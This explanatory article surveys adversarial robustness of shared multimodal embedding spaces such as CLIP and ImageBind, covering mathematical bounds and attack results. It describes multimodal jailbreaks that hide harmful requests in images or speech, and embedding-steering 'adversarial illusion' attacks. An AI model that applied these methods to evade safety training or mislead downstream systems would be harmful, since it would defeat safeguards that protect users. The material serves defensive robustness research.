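# Robust shared representations across all combinations of input modalities in multimodal models

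## Shared representations and what it means for one to be robust

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes more than one kind of input, or modality. Modalities include text, images, sound and video, and less commonly thermal images and depth maps. Many of these models turn each input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and place the vectors from all modalities in one common space. In this shared representation, the vectors for a photograph of a dog, a recording of a bark and the words "A dog." are close together, and the vector for a photograph of a car is farther away.

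Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) at Meta built *ImageBind*, a shared representation space for six modalities. An example published with the code compares captions, pictures and recordings of a dog, a car and a bird. When the dog picture is compared with the three captions, "A dog." receives 99.8% of the match score. The match with the recordings is weaker but still correct, with 81% for the bark, 11% for the car and 8% for the bird.

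Shared representation spaces are attractive because a search engine, classifier or chatbot built on one works for every modality at once. The same property worries security researchers, because an altered picture or sound can mislead everything built on the space. A robust shared representation must resist deliberate manipulation whichever inputs are present and whichever of them the attacker controls, which is a much broader requirement than resisting a doctored photograph.

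### Three designs

In the first design each modality has its own encoder, the part of the model that turns an input into a vector. The vector is the input's embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, set the pattern with CLIP, which joins an image encoder to a text encoder. They trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet and the text that came with them. To measure how close two embeddings are, they used cosine similarity:

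cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The training is contrastive, meaning that the encoders learn from wrong pairs as well as right ones. A batch of N pictures and N captions allows N × N pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. With a dog, a car and a bird there are three real pairs and six false ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion false ones at every step. For an item with embedding q and true partner k⁺, the contrastive loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

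L = −log [ exp(q · k⁺ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over every candidate partner in the batch, the true one included. Each embedding has length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine similarity. The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies differences. Radford and colleagues compute the loss from picture to caption and from caption to picture, and average the two.

As an invented but realistic example, suppose the dog picture has a cosine similarity of 0.40 with the bark, 0.30 with the car recording and 0.29 with the bird, and that τ is 0.05, one of the values that Girdhar and colleagues tried. Dividing the similarities by τ gives 8, 6 and 5.8, whose exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 330. The bark's share of the total is 80%, the car's is 11% and the bird's is 9%, very close to the published shares. The loss is −log 0.80, or about 0.22.

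Two consequences matter for security. First, the 80% probability comes from a lead of only 0.10 in cosine similarity, so an attacker who could lower the first similarity and raise the second by a little more than 0.05 each would change the model's answer from dog to car. Second, the loss is low whenever the right partner's similarity is sufficiently higher than those of the wrong ones, so the picture and the bark need not have the same vector, and in general they do not.

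ImageBind added to CLIP a way to align several modalities without collecting every kind of pair. Six modalities make fifteen possible pairings, but Girdhar and colleagues trained on only five, each joining images or video to one other modality. None of the training pairs joined sound to text, yet the model sorted recordings into 50 classes by their written names with 66.9% accuracy, against 68.6% for an earlier model that had learned from sound and text together. Later bind-style encoders keep this approach, such as *EBind* (Broadbent, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which uses one encoder each for images, text, video, audio and 3D data. In *Fusion Embedding*, Tonmoy and Hoque (2026) showed that the linking modality need not be images. They aligned audio to text alone, on top of a frozen model that already covered text, images and video, and the resulting model could match sounds with images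 without any audio-visual training pairs.

Because the modalities share a space, an embedding from one can also replace an embedding from another. Girdhar and colleagues took an object detector that normally works from class names and replaced the text embedding with the embedding of a bark. The detector located the dog in the picture with no retraining. Such a component accepts vectors from any modality in the space, so an attacker who can steer the embedding of a sound can influence software that its developers designed only for text.

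The second design combines several inputs to make one decision, as when a system uses both the pictures and the soundtrack of a clip to recognise an event. Combining the inputs is called fusion. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the process as three operations. An encoder turns each input Xᵢ into features Zᵢ, a fusion function combines Z₁ to Zₙ into a joint representation, and an output layer turns the joint representation into an answer. Fusion can be as simple as joining the feature vectors end to end or pooling them. It can also use cross-modal attention, in which the features of one modality guide how the network processes another. If one input is manipulated, the others may outweigh its effect on the answer, or it may change how the network processes them.

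Chatbots that accept pictures mostly follow the third design, which feeds other modalities into a language model as if they were text. A language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model in which a CLIP encoder turns the picture into features and a trained matrix converts those features into vectors of the same size as the word vectors. The language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the converted image as a short sequence of "visual words". Sound can be added in the same way. A language model that takes text, images, audio and often video in one network is called omni-modal.

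The designs share parts, and the newest systems combine them. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so a weakness in the first design can carry over to the third. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, argue that separate encoders lose the interactions between modalities and handle mixed inputs poorly. Their model starts from Google's Gemini and embeds any combination of text, images, audio and video as a single vector. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, do the same in a much smaller open model that combines all three designs. Its encoders turn pictures and sounds into tokens, one network processes the whole sequence, and the average of that network's outputs becomes an embedding, which they train partly with a contrastive loss.

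By default, the sequence being averaged contains up to 280 positions for a picture and 25 for each second of sound, whereas a short typed question takes perhaps ten. Attention mixes information between positions, so these counts do not translate directly into influence, but an attacker who controls the picture still controls most of the sequence.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. In *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) say two groups discovered such perturbations independently in 2013. Their example is an altered stop sign that an image classifier classifies as a speed limit sign.

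The perturbation budget, ε, defines how small a perturbation must be. Most commonly, it limits how much any single input value can change. With a budget of 4/255, each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, can rise or fall by at most 4. Such a change is hard to see, but a 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 of these values, and the attacker can change all of them at once, each in the most harmful direction, so the small effects add up.

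To find those directions, an attacker usually computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, which shows how to change each value to increase the loss. Projected gradient descent, the standard test method, repeatedly takes a small step in that direction and moves the result back within the budget if it falls outside. Attacks can be untargeted, aiming for any wrong answer, or targeted, aiming for a particular one. In a shared space, the target can come from a different modality. For example, an attacker can alter a picture of a dog so that its embedding is close to that of a car sound.

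Perturbation budgets do not transfer directly between modalities. Jain and colleagues give each modality its own budget, written εᵢ. Images and sound have continuous values, so they can always be changed slightly. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the closest equivalent is swapping a letter or substituting a synonym. Because 4/255 of a pixel's range cannot be converted into a number of altered words, a claim that a model is robust "in all modalities" means little without a stated budget for each.

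The attacker's knowledge also matters. An attacker with white-box access has the full model and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, and must either search through repeated queries or prepare the attack on another model and hope it transfers. Grey-box access falls between the two. Multimodal systems blur these categories because developers often use an unmodified public encoder in a private product. Shayegani and colleagues point out that this effectively gives the attacker white-box access to that component.

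The main defence is adversarial training. At each step the developer searches for a perturbation within the budget that raises the loss, then adjusts the model to do better on the altered input. Researchers report both clean accuracy, measured on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, measured on inputs under a stated attack. A weak attack can make robust accuracy look too high. Shayegani and colleagues note that new defences have repeatedly proved weak against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Certified robustness avoids that problem by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the output, but the proof doesn't cover perturbations outside that budget.

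Both kinds of defence need a decision about which inputs the attacker may touch. With one modality there is nothing to decide.

### The problem and its cases

Suppose a model accepts n modalities. An input combination S is the non-empty set of modalities present in a given input, and an attacked set A is the non-empty subset of S that the attacker can alter. The model is robust across all combinations if, for every S and every A within S, the representation, or at least the behaviour based on it, remains correct however the attacker perturbs the inputs in A, as long as each perturbation stays within its budget.

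The meaning of "correct" depends on the use. For an embedding, it might mean that the altered dog picture still lies closer to "A dog." than to any other caption. For a chatbot, it means that the model still answers correctly and still refuses requests it would have refused without the alteration. The condition on behaviour is often easier to meet, since an embedding can drift some way before the answer changes.

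With text and images there are five cases:

| Modalities present | Modalities attacked |
|---|---|
| Text | Text |
| Image | Image |
| Text and image | Text |
| Text and image | Image |
| Text and image | Text and image |

Each of n modalities can be absent, present and clean, or present and attacked, which gives 3ⁿ arrangements. Of these, 2ⁿ involve no attack, leaving 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ cases with at least one attacked modality. That is 9 − 4 = 5 cases for two modalities, 81 − 16 = 65 for four, and 729 − 64 = 665 for ImageBind's six. The cases overlap because an attacker who can alter two inputs may choose to alter only one, so the count overstates the work required.

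One set of weights has to handle every combination of input modalities, and in use the model isn't told which case it is in. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this a premise of their survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, writing that defences "can no longer presume which modality is compromised". A filter that cleans up images, for example, doesn't help when the problem is in the audio.

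Most evidence about multimodal robustness concerns images and text. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 peer-reviewed studies of attacks and weaknesses in multimodal language models, of which 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

### Three requirements under one word

People who call a multimodal model robust may mean any of three things, and a model can have one without the others.

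Stability under small perturbations means that if the input changes by no more than ε, the embedding or the answer should hardly change. Perturbation budgets and adversarial training address this property. It is the robustness requirement best suited to mathematical treatment, because it comes with a distance and a limit.

Handling missing inputs is a separate requirement from withstanding small changes to them. A model that always had both pictures and sound in training might tolerate tiny changes to either and still produce nonsense when one is missing. ImageBind shows how unequal the modalities can be, even without an attacker. When tested on finding video clips from written descriptions, it ranked the correct clip first 36.8% of the time using both pictures and sound, 36.1% using pictures alone and 6.8% using sound alone. Inputs can also be left out by design. Schechter Vera and colleagues,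 for example, let developers save memory by loading their model without its audio encoder, its vision encoder or both. An attacker who can block a sensor can also choose which combination of inputs the model receives.

Equal safety for equal meaning requires that a model that refuses a harmful request in typed form also refuse it when someone speaks it or writes it inside a picture. Perturbation budgets don't apply here, because no small perturbation turns a typed sentence into a photograph of that sentence. A model could therefore be stable around every input it receives and still grant requests in images that it refuses in text. A shared space doesn't guarantee equal safety either. Contrastive training only brings inputs with like meanings closer together than inputs with unlike ones, so some distance can remain between a typed request and its spoken or pictured form, and a refusal learned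 from text may not extend that far.

The question first arose from that last requirement. In a 2023 survey, Shayegani and colleagues discussed jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. One jailbreak they described splits the request between harmless, generic text and an image that contains the rest. Developers had done safety training only on text, and the harmful content came in through the image. The survey concluded that the field needed "new alignment approaches that work across all input modalities".

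"Alignment" has two senses in this literature. It can mean training a model to behave safely, or it can mean mapping different inputs into one space, which Li and colleagues call "modality alignment". Better modality alignment does not guarantee that a model behaves safely. In 2023, Shayegani and colleagues knew of no defences established specifically for multimodal language models. They listed existing methods that might carry over, including input filtering, certified robustness and adversarial training.

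## Mathematical results on what a shared representation can and cannot resist

Some parts of this problem have exact answers. A few make the task smaller than the count of 65 cases suggests, while others show that a guarantee can be mathematically correct and still fail to provide what its users wanted.

### Reducing 65 cases to 15

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on several inputs using one budget for each modality. An attacker with budgets r₁ and r₂ can change up to r₁ elements of the first input, such as pixels, and up to r₂ elements of the second, such as audio frames. The attacker can combine any allowed version of the first input with any allowed version of the second.

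If a model withstands every attack on picture and sound together, it also withstands every attack on only one of them when both are present, because an attacker who controls only the picture is a special case with a sound budget of zero. The same argument works for any number n of modalities. For each combination of inputs, it is enough to consider the case in which the attacker controls every input present, which reduces the number of cases from 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ − 1.

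| Modalities | Cases with at least one attacked input | Cases after the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 19 | 7 |
| 4 | 65 | 15 |
| 6 | 665 | 63 |

The reduction assumes that each modality's budget stays the same whichever other modalities the attacker controls. Suppose the budgets are 4/255 for images and 0.01 for audio. If an attacker who leaves the audio unchanged can then perturb the image by up to 8/255, robustness to the joint attack does not guarantee robustness to that attack.

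The result also concerns true robustness, which may differ from measured robustness. A search over both inputs at once has more directions to explore and may miss a perturbation that a search over the picture alone would find. Experimenters therefore still have reason to test partial attacks, although a proof of robustness to the joint attack would make those tests unnecessary.

If an attacker's budget is large enough to replace every input at once, no model can answer correctly about the originals. A model with three inputs might still answer correctly when only one is replaced, by relying on the other two, so attacks on only some of the inputs are worth studying separately at that budget.

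In general, the 15 cases cannot be reduced further, because a model that is robust with all inputs present may not be robust when some are missing. For example, a model might have a robust picture encoder and a fragile sound encoder, and use sound only when it has no picture. Altering the sound then has no effect when a picture is present, but can change the answer when sound is the only input. Real models can also rely more on one input than another, as ImageBind's video search did with pictures.

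Bind-style encoders are an exception. Each encoder processes only its own input, so a picture's embedding is the same whether or not a recording comes with it. If a developer with four modalities could guarantee the stability of all four encoders, that would cover every comparison between their embeddings.

### Guarantees for one encoder at a time

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, rely on this idea in FARE, a method that trains CLIP's image encoder to keep its embeddings nearly still under attack. They justify it with an inequality. Let φ_Org(x) be the original encoder's embedding of picture x, φ_FT(x) the embedding after further training, and ψ(t) the embedding of a text t. Then

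|cos(φ_FT(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_Org(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min(2/‖φ_Org(x)‖, 2/‖φ_FT(x)‖) · ‖φ_FT(x) − φ_Org(x)‖

The right-hand side does not contain t, so if the picture's embedding moves only a little relative to its length, its similarity to any text changes only a little, including texts nobody considered during training.

As stated, the inequality compares two encoders on the same picture, but its proof needs only two image vectors, so one of them can come from an attacked picture. *RLBind* (Lu, 2025) writes the inequality in that form and applies the resulting training objective to the image, audio, thermal and video encoders of LanguageBind, a bind-style model that aligns every other modality to text.

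The proof has two steps. First, because the text vector is scaled to length 1, its dot product with the difference between the two scaled image vectors is at most the length of that difference. Second, the triangle inequality shows that this length is at most twice the distance between the unscaled image vectors, divided by the length of either one, which gives the factor of 2.

For embeddings that already have length 1, as in CLIP-style comparison, elementary algebra gives a simpler version. Suppose an attack moves an image embedding u to u′, a distance of at most γ, and leaves the text embedding t alone. Then

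|u′ · t − u · t| = |(u′ − u) · t| ≤ ‖u′ − u‖ ≤ γ

If the attacker also moves the other embedding, from v to v′, by at most γ, the change splits into two such terms:

u′ · v′ − u · v = (u′ − u) · v′ + u · (v′ − v)

Each term is at most γ in size, so the similarity changes by at most 2γ. This bound holds for any pair of modalities and does not grow as a developer adds more. The result helps defenders of systems that only compare embeddings, because their work grows with the number of encoders rather than the number of combinations.

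How small γ must be depends on the gap in similarity between correct and incorrect labels. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) reports an average similarity of 0.2878 between ImageBind's embeddings of pictures and their correct labels, and 0.0892 for randomly mismatched pairs, a gap of about 0.20. If the attacker can move only the picture's embedding, the correct label's score can fall by γ and the wrong label's score can rise by γ, so the label is safe as long as 2γ is below 0.20, or γ is below about 0.10. If the attacker can also move the embeddings of both labels, each score can change by 2γ, and the limit falls to about 0.05.

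These limits describe an average picture and an average wrong label. The classifier picks the label with the highest score, so the strongest wrong label matters more than the average one. Many pictures therefore have a much smaller margin, and ImageBind was right on only 67% of unaltered pictures in this test. For other pictures, the limit of 0.10 can be too strict, because it assumes the worst possible placement of the two labels. A tighter elementary bound on the change in the gap is γ times the distance between the label embeddings. For two labels with a cosine similarity of 0.5, that distance is 1, and the safe γ doubles to 0.20.

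The same inequality gives a minimum for how far an attack has moved an embedding. Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind by changing each colour value by at most 1/255, which raised the average similarity to a label of their choosing from 0.09 to 0.57. A rise of 0.48 requires an average movement of at least 0.48, nearly five times the safe distance, so ImageBind as released is far from meeting the guarantee's condition.

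Training can considerably reduce how far an attack moves an embedding. On 500 pictures attacked with a budget of 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues found an average squared movement of 903.8 for the original CLIP and 81.9 for a FARE encoder trained at the same budget, both measured from the original clean embedding. The square roots give typical distances of about 30 and 9. The embeddings do not have length 1, so these distances are not comparable with γ. If an embedding moves by 9, the FARE inequality guarantees that every similarity stays within 0.10 of its original value only if the embedding has a length of at least 180. A stronger attack than the one used for these measurements might also find larger movements.

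Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, replace such measurements with a proof. Their method adds random Gaussian noise to the input and averages the encoder's output over the noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. They define a score Ŝ = ½(1 + c), where c is the average cosine similarity between the clean embedding and the noisy ones. For any perturbation of length at most ε, the similarity between the averaged embedding of the attacked input and the original clean embedding is at least

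2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − ε/σ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) is greater than ε/σ. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and length means the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, known as the ℓ2 norm.

With invented values of σ = 0.25 and c = 0.90, Ŝ is 0.95, and the formula guarantees a similarity of at least 0.5 for perturbations of length up to 0.25 × (1.645 − 0.674), or about 0.24. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture by 4/255 produces a perturbation of length about 6.1, which is 25 times as long. A similarity of 0.5 is also a loose guarantee, because it allows a unit-length embedding to move a distance of 1. Keeping that distance within 0.10 requires a similarity of at least 0.995, which the formula does not guarantee for these values even with no perturbation.

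Xia and colleagues raise Ŝ by adding a denoiser before the encoder and a small correction network after it, without retraining the encoder. They also extend the bound to predictions based on cosine similarity, such as classification and image-text retrieval. Stability can therefore be proved at the encoder level, but proving some stability is much easier than proving that the label will not change under perturbations within the usual budget.

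### Why the guarantee weakens after fusion

The 2γ bound depends on the final step being a dot product. A chatbot passes its image and text vectors through many layers, each of which can enlarge a small difference. The standard measure of this enlargement is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input. If a fusion network has Lipschitz constant L and each of its n input embeddings changes by at most γ, its output changes by at most Lγ√n. This bound is also elementary, and it is useful only if L is known and small.

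Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product self-attention, which mixes information between positions in a sequence, has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that, for inputs of limited size, the local Lipschitz constant of one self-attention operation is at most C√n, where n is now the length of the sequence and C depends on the model's weights and the size of the vectors. With ordinary text in BERT and GPT-2, the constant grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of n, but the paper also constructs inputs for which it grew as √n. For a picture that takes up 280 positions, the fourth root is about 4 and the square root about 17. An attacker looks for the inputs on which a network is least stable, so its behaviour on ordinary text is a poor guide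 to the worst case.

The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply. If ten layers could each double a difference, the bound for the whole stack would be 1,024 times the original movement, and a γ of 0.10 would guarantee nothing useful. A real network may never approach this upper limit, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that the network is vulnerable. The lack of a guarantee is also avoidable, since Kim and colleagues designed a variant of self-attention with a finite Lipschitz constant.

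Schlarmann and colleagues train only the class token, the single vector that summarises a picture, while the open chatbots LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the vectors for all the image tokens. Training on every token took more computation and brought no improvement in their early experiments, so training on the class token alone seems to work in practice. But a bound on how far the class token can move does not limit how far the vectors these chatbots receive can move.

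According to a theorem in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022), an attack on sound or pictures alone can change a fusion network's prediction for some sample, even when the other input is clean. The theorem establishes this only for at least one sample, but *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports that the problem is common in standard fusion models with three inputs.

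### When small changes alter the meaning

All these guarantees assume that a small change to an input leaves its true label unchanged. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines cases where the label does change. Familiar adversarial examples exploit excessive sensitivity, where the model's prediction changes even though the true label stays the same. Excessive invariance is the opposite error, in which a small change alters the true label but not the model's prediction. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and an overly invariant model still classifies it as a 3.

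They call a distance aligned with a task if every input is closer to all the inputs that share its label than to any input with a different label. Distances between pixel values do not have this property. Suppose the nearest 5 is 20 pixels away from a certain 3, and a slanted version of the same 3 is 60 pixels away (an invented figure). No single robustness radius can cover the slanted 3 and exclude the 5. Training for robustness up to 15 pixels leaves the slanted 3 unprotected, so the model may get it wrong, while training up to 60 pixels protects it but also teaches the model to call the 5 a 3.

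A correct proof of robustness can be misleading if the changes it covers are large enough to alter what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues tested a published digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% when each pixel can change by up to 0.4 of its range. They altered 100 digits within that limit and asked people to label the results. The model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's new labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, the model agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof correctly guaranteed that the model's answers would stay the same, but many of the altered pictures called for a different answer.

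Zhang and colleagues extended the argument to shared embeddings. A developer would like a rule that if two inputs are within ε of each other, their embeddings are within γ. They showed one perturbation larger than 0.3 that leaves a picture looking much the same, and another smaller than 0.3 that makes it visibly different. Since ε would have to be above 0.3 to cover the first and below 0.3 to exclude the second, no pixel threshold ε separates all the harmless changes from all the meaningful ones.

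However, a budget of 0.3 is about 77/255, some 19 times the common budget of 4/255, and the conflict is much milder for small budgets. Any picture can turn into any other in at most ⌈1/ε⌉ steps, by blends that are each within ε of the one before. If the rule holds at every step, the two pictures' embeddings are at most γ⌈1/ε⌉ apart, a limit that loosens as ε shrinks.

With ε = 0.3, there are at most four steps. If γ is 0.10, the limit from the ImageBind example, no two pictures can have embeddings more than 0.40 apart. Embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart, so such an encoder could barely distinguish pictures. With ε = 4/255, there are up to 64 steps, which allow a distance of 6.4. Unit vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the calculation places no restriction on the encoder at that budget, but it doesn't show that a suitable encoder exists either.

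The examples from natural images also use perturbations larger than 4/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print, and perturbations of 25/255 that reliably fool people who label small photographs. They worked mainly with handwritten digits because researchers had not managed to train comparably robust models on harder images. The trade-off is therefore a serious objection to large pixel budgets but only a weak one to the small ones that most multimodal studies use.

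### Whether a better distance would help

One response is to replace pixel distance with a distance based on meaning. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a perfectly aligned distance is exactly as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, a developer can classify any input using one labelled example per class, because the nearest example always has the right label. Conversely, a developer with a perfect classifier can set the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

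This result is an equivalence, not a proof of impossibility. Researchers can't simplify the problem by first writing down the right distance and then training a model to be robust under it, because writing down that distance already requires solving the whole problem. An imperfect distance could still be much better than counting pixels.

Serving many tasks at once creates a further difficulty for a shared embedding. Zhang and colleagues knew of no distance between inputs that captures similarity of meaning independently of the task. Existing perceptual distances reflected the labels of particular image classifiers. Under the strict definition, no task-independent distance can exist. For example, given a red car, a blue car and a red ball, a task that sorts by object requires the red car to be closer to the blue car than to the red ball, while a task that sorts by colour requires the opposite.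 No single distance can be aligned with both tasks.

But a shared representation can store object and colour in different directions instead of relying on a single aligned distance. Comparing an embedding with the text "a car" or "something red" then picks out the relevant direction. One distance and one radius can't define robustness for all future tasks, so a developer would need to state which differences an embedding must preserve and which it may ignore, and the answer might vary across the input space.

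Tramèr and colleagues proved the trade-off for a model's final classification and state that it implies nothing about the layers underneath, where a shared representation is found. They cite evidence of an opposite effect in those layers, which is that robust models make it harder to find two inputs with different meanings and nearly the same internal representation. For embeddings, Zhang and colleagues add a counterexample to a uniform pixel budget, which is narrower than a theorem about every possible encoder.

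A classifier that always agrees with people makes neither of the two errors, so not every model has to make one of them. The trade-off limits what developers can achieve by enforcing stability within a fixed distance, and other training methods may do better. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained their digit models on slightly rotated and shifted pictures, the models agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but they still did worse than an undefended model when the training budget was large.

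### From text to audio and back

Perturbation budgets do not apply to the requirement that a model treat a spoken request like the same request in text. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, proved a theorem that does. They consider an omni-modal model and a set of prompts, each in a written and a spoken version. Inside the model, the written prompts produce one distribution of representations, P_text, and the spoken prompts produce another, P_audio. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

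KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) = average over P_audio of log(P_audio(z) / P_text(z))

where z is a representation. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The theorem states that if it is at most δ, then

|Pr(unsafe output from audio) − Pr(unsafe output from text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

To prove this, let f(z) be the probability that the model gives an unsafe answer when its internal representation is z. The rest of the network is the same for both modalities, so f is too. The overall probability of an unsafe answer is the average of f over P_text for writing and over P_audio for speech. Because f is always between 0 and 1, the two averages can differ by no more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(δ/2).

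With δ = 0.02, the square root is 0.10, so if a set of written jailbreaks succeeds 80% of the time, the spoken versions must succeed at least 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this the alignment curse because aligning speech more closely with text makes attacks carry over more reliably.

The proof holds whether or not the output is harmful, so the theorem also shows that safety transfers between modalities. If a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of a set of written requests, it gives them to at most 12% of the spoken versions when δ is 0.02. Chen and colleagues also include this version. The table applies both bounds to three divergences they estimated for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, using jailbreaks from three methods, and to δ = 2, where the bounds stop being informative.

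| Divergence δ | Largest difference √(δ/2) | Audio success if text success is 80% | Unsafe audio answers if the text rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | At least 70% | At most 12% |
| 0.22 | 0.33 | At least 47% | At most 35% |
| 2 | 1.00 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 3.33 | 1.29 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The bound is rather loose for rare events, the ones that matter for safety. δ would have to be under 0.0002 to guarantee that a 2% rate in text stays below 3% in speech. The looseness comes partly from Pinsker's inequality. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates directly, which cannot exceed δ, lowers the 12% bound in the first row to about 5%.

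The proof also does not depend on the modality being audio. The theorem holds for a typed request and a photograph of the same words if the two distributions inside the model are close enough. This condition is demanding, because the divergence would be infinite if a test could always identify the prompt's modality from the representation. By contrast, a system that transcribes speech perfectly and then processes only the transcript has zero divergence. It treats the spoken and typed versions identically, whether it handles them well or badly.

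The theorem gives only a sufficient condition for jailbreaks to transfer and implies nothing about transfer above δ = 2, so jailbreaks may still transfer when δ is large.

For the theorem to apply to a real model, the representation z must contain everything about the prompt that influences the answer. Otherwise, f would not be the same function for both modalities. Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence by compressing the representations to 15 dimensions and training a simple classifier to tell audio from text. Compression can hide differences but never create them, so the true divergence may be larger than the estimate, and the calculated bounds are best read as predictions. When the estimated δ was 0.02, the average harmfulness scores were 0.84 for text and 0.75 for audio, a difference of 0.09.

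The theorem is also about averages over a set of prompts. A maximum difference of 0.10 would allow the model to handle one spoken prompt in ten completely differently from its written version, and an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

Most importantly for robustness, the theorem covers only recordings that belong to the distribution P_audio, such as plain spoken versions of written prompts. An attacker who perturbs the sound can push the representation where no written prompt reaches. The divergence for such recordings could be very large, and it can't be estimated from a δ measured on ordinary speech. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for defences, noting that signal-level perturbations may be designed to break the match between text and audio on which the transfer of safety depends. Covering these perturbations would take a separate bound on how far they can move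 the audio representation, and standard attention makes such a bound difficult to obtain after fusion.

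## Attack experiments on shared embedding spaces

The ImageBind similarities used above to calculate a safety margin come from an attack study by Zhang and colleagues. They tested whether an attacker could give any picture or recording the embedding of something unrelated while changing it so little that people would still see or hear the original. They called the altered inputs adversarial illusions.

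### Steering one embedding towards another

The attack starts from an input x in one modality, such as a picture, and a target y in another, such as a caption of the attacker's choice. It searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

1 − cos(θ_image(x + δ), θ_text(y))

where θ_image and θ_text are the model's encoders and no value in δ may exceed the budget ε. The search method is ordinary projected gradient descent. The formula contains no class label and no chatbot answer, only two embeddings and the angle between them.

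Zhang and colleagues tried this on ImageBind and on AudioCLIP, a similar model for text, images and sound. They drew 100 random items from each of four datasets and gave each item a random target, which makes the attack harder than one that only has to cause some mistake.

With a perturbation budget of 1/255, ImageBind matched 93% of the altered pictures to the attacker's label, and their average similarity to that label was 0.57. At 16/255, the attack succeeded every time and the average similarity rose to 0.96, compared with 0.29 between real pictures and their correct labels. AudioCLIP was about as vulnerable, matching 90% of pictures to the attacker's label at 1/255 and all of them at 4/255.

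A separate image classifier that doesn't use ImageBind gave 85% of the pictures their original label before the alteration and 77% after it. It never gave an altered picture the label the attacker wanted. So the perturbations exploited ImageBind's encoder without making the pictures look like their targets.

Attacks on sound also worked. With a budget of 0.05, they made ImageBind give every altered recording the attacker's label, even though it was never trained on pairs of sound and text. On thermal images, the attack succeeded every time with a budget of 8/255, but that test had only two labels, "person" and "street", and ImageBind already mislabeled 32% of the unaltered images.

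### Why one perturbation misleads many tasks

In a system built on a shared encoder, the encoder θ turns the input into an embedding e, and a second component φ turns e into a label, a search result, a picture or some text. Because φ never receives the original input, it will treat the altered picture and the attacker's caption in nearly the same way if their embeddings are nearly the same, whatever its task is. The attacker therefore only needs to know θ, and can make the altered picture before φ exists.

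Two embeddings of length 1 with a similarity of 0.96 are √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.28, apart. The bound from the previous section then keeps the altered picture's similarity to any third embedding within 0.28 of the caption's similarity to it. This holds even for embeddings of sounds and thermal images that the attacker never used. At a similarity of 0.57, the distance is 0.93, so the bound guarantees very little. The attack still fooled classification 93% of the time because the altered picture only has to be more similar to the target label than to the other labels.

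Attacks need a closer embedding match to control generation than to fool classification. Zhang and colleagues passed altered embeddings to BindDiffusion, which produces pictures from ImageBind embeddings. At 16/255, a classifier recognised the attacker's target in 64% of the generated pictures, whereas it recognised the original subject in only 42% of pictures generated from unaltered inputs. A weaker attack that reached a similarity of only 0.26 fooled classification 98% of the time but never fooled picture generation. When more searching raised the similarity to 0.37, the attack on generation succeeded 38% of the time.

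They also altered thermal images to match the text "A criminal with a gun" and had a language model describe them from their embeddings. Another model flagged about two-thirds of the descriptions for unsafe content, and none of the descriptions of the original images.

Researchers later designed attacks to improve on these results for generation. ImageBind's embeddings cluster by modality, a separation called the modality gap, so an image tends to be much closer to an unrelated image than to an unrelated text. If an attack moves an image's embedding all the way to a caption's, it ends up in a region where real images are rare, and a component trained on real images may handle it badly.

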